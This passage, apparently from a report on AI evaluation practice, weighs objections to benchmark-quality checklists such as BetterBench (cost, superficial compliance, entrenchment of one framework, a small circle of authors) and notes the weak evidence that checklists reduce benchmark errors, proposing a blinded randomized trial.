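### Cost, paper compliance and entrenchment

Checklists take time that small projects may not have. Inspect Evals, for example, had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in late 2025. Reuel and colleagues reply that many improvements are easy, such as naming a contact person, and Liu estimates that each of his checks needs only a few lines of code. Keeping records can also save money by avoiding the need to repeat lost runs. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of testing the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

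The replies are convincing for checks that software can do, but less so for those that need experts. OpenAI's engineers made 1,430 reviews of suspect tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and few academic groups could pay for that. Reuel and colleagues admit that requiring experts could shut out researchers with less money and fewer connections. A sensible compromise would be to run the automated checks on every test and save expert review for tests that influence decisions about releasing a model.

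Developers can also satisfy a checklist without making a test much better. BetterBench has 14 design criteria, all with equal weight. A benchmark that fully met ten and ignored four would average 10.7, above the level that Reuel and colleagues call reasonably good. The four could include expert involvement and validation of the automatic scorer. Reuel and colleagues rightly answer that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none, but a good rating may also lead people to trust the benchmark more than they should. Publishing the score for each criterion, as BetterBench's website does, reduces this risk for readers who look beyond the average.

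The third objection is that official standards could entrench whichever tool meets them first. A standard can reduce this risk by specifying what testers must publish and letting them choose the software. Masters and colleagues built rollout cards into their own software, ERGON, but any framework can produce them.

The view that new benchmarks prevent entrenchment has some theoretical support. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) simulates testers who either adopt an existing benchmark or, occasionally, publish a new one. It measures concentration by squaring each benchmark's share of use and adding the results, which gives 1 if everyone uses the same benchmark and 0.2 if five are used equally. Even a small flow of new benchmarks kept concentration below 0.2, while penalising reuse had less effect. This is mildly encouraging for benchmarks,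 but if people write all the new ones for the same framework, those benchmarks will still depend on its scorers and defaults.

The standards also come from a fairly small circle. Sayash Kapoor helped write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and the October survey, and he led the work on HAL. Cozmin Ududec of UK AISI co-wrote both the checklist and the survey, and Anka Reuel, who led BetterBench, co-wrote the survey. These people have relevant experience, and it is useful for them to share it with each other. But when their documents recommend the same practice, readers shouldn't count the recommendations as independent endorsements.

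### Evidence that a checklist reduces errors

These surveys measure how many benchmarks follow good practices, but not whether those benchmarks have fewer errors. Reuel and colleagues found that better-designed benchmarks tended to be more usable (a correlation of 0.69). However, the same reviewers scored both qualities from the same list, and neither score counts wrong answers or faulty tests.

CVE-Bench is the best evidence that a checklist can help. Zhu and colleagues used one to find faults in the benchmark, and scores fell after the repairs. But this is one benchmark, and careful reviewers might have found the same faults without a checklist.

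Zhu and colleagues recommend checking a coding benchmark's tests by hand, and they cite SWE-bench Verified as an example. Its reviewers still missed many faulty tasks (see section 4). The review could have helped, since the original set may well have been worse, but it did not guarantee a sound benchmark.

A fairer trial would apply the checklist to a randomly chosen half of a group of new benchmarks. Auditors who didn't know which half had got the checklist would then count the faults in both. They would need to examine the scoring code and stored runs as well as the questions, because a checklist might reduce one kind of fault without affecting the others.
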